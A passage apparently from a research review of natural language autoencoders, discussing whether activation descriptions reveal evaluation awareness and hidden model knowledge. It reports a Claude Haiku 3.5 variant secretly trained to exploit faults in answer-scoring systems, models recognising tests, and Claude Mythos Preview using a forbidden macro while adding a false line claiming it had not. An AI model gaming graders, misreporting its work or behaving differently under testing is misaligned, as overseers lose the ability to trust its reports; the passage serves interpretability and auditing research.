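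Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about whether models know when someone is testing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in real use, and tended to mention it less when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that responded only to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. This seems right, and a better experiment could use odd-looking prompts from real users and realistic tests that the model has some other reason to recognise.

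### Testing for knowledge that people cannot check

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions reveal things that a model can't report itself. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and three facts about texts: a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen for each fact in 32 ways, giving it either the text or only descriptions of a few of its activations from reading the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly every wording. The researchers could tell that the extra information was true because records of the texts supplied the right answers.

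But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone. The experiment therefore shows that descriptions can reveal what a weak model fails to report, but not that they can reveal what no person or other system could work out.

Another test was about why a model had made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark and checked whether Qwen's answer changed. Another model then tried to work out from a description whether the mark had misled Qwen. It stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in a different situation.

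Longer training made the descriptions less useful for identifying historical periods and the methods behind mathematical answers, even while the reconstructed activations kept getting closer to the originals. This supports Šekrst and Geld's objection by showing that a description can become better at identifying an activation while becoming less informative to readers.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false statements by adding a short final stage of training, in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. That model could judge only verifiable claims, such as what the text was about. It is unclear whether the descriptions also became more truthful about Qwen's own thinking. This is the problem of the vault again, because the training covers claims that are easy to check, and people most need to know about the others.

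In the most realistic of these tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known faults in the systems that score a model's answers. With the descriptions, the agent could discover this without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The researchers could still grade the agent's report because the behavior had been planted and someone knew the answer.

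In real investigations, researchers have no known correct answer to check a description against. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. The descriptions of its activations presented the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The program confirms that the declaration was false, but the evidence about the motive is the description itself. The researchers tested a comparable claim by experiment only in the much simpler case of the odd and even numbers.
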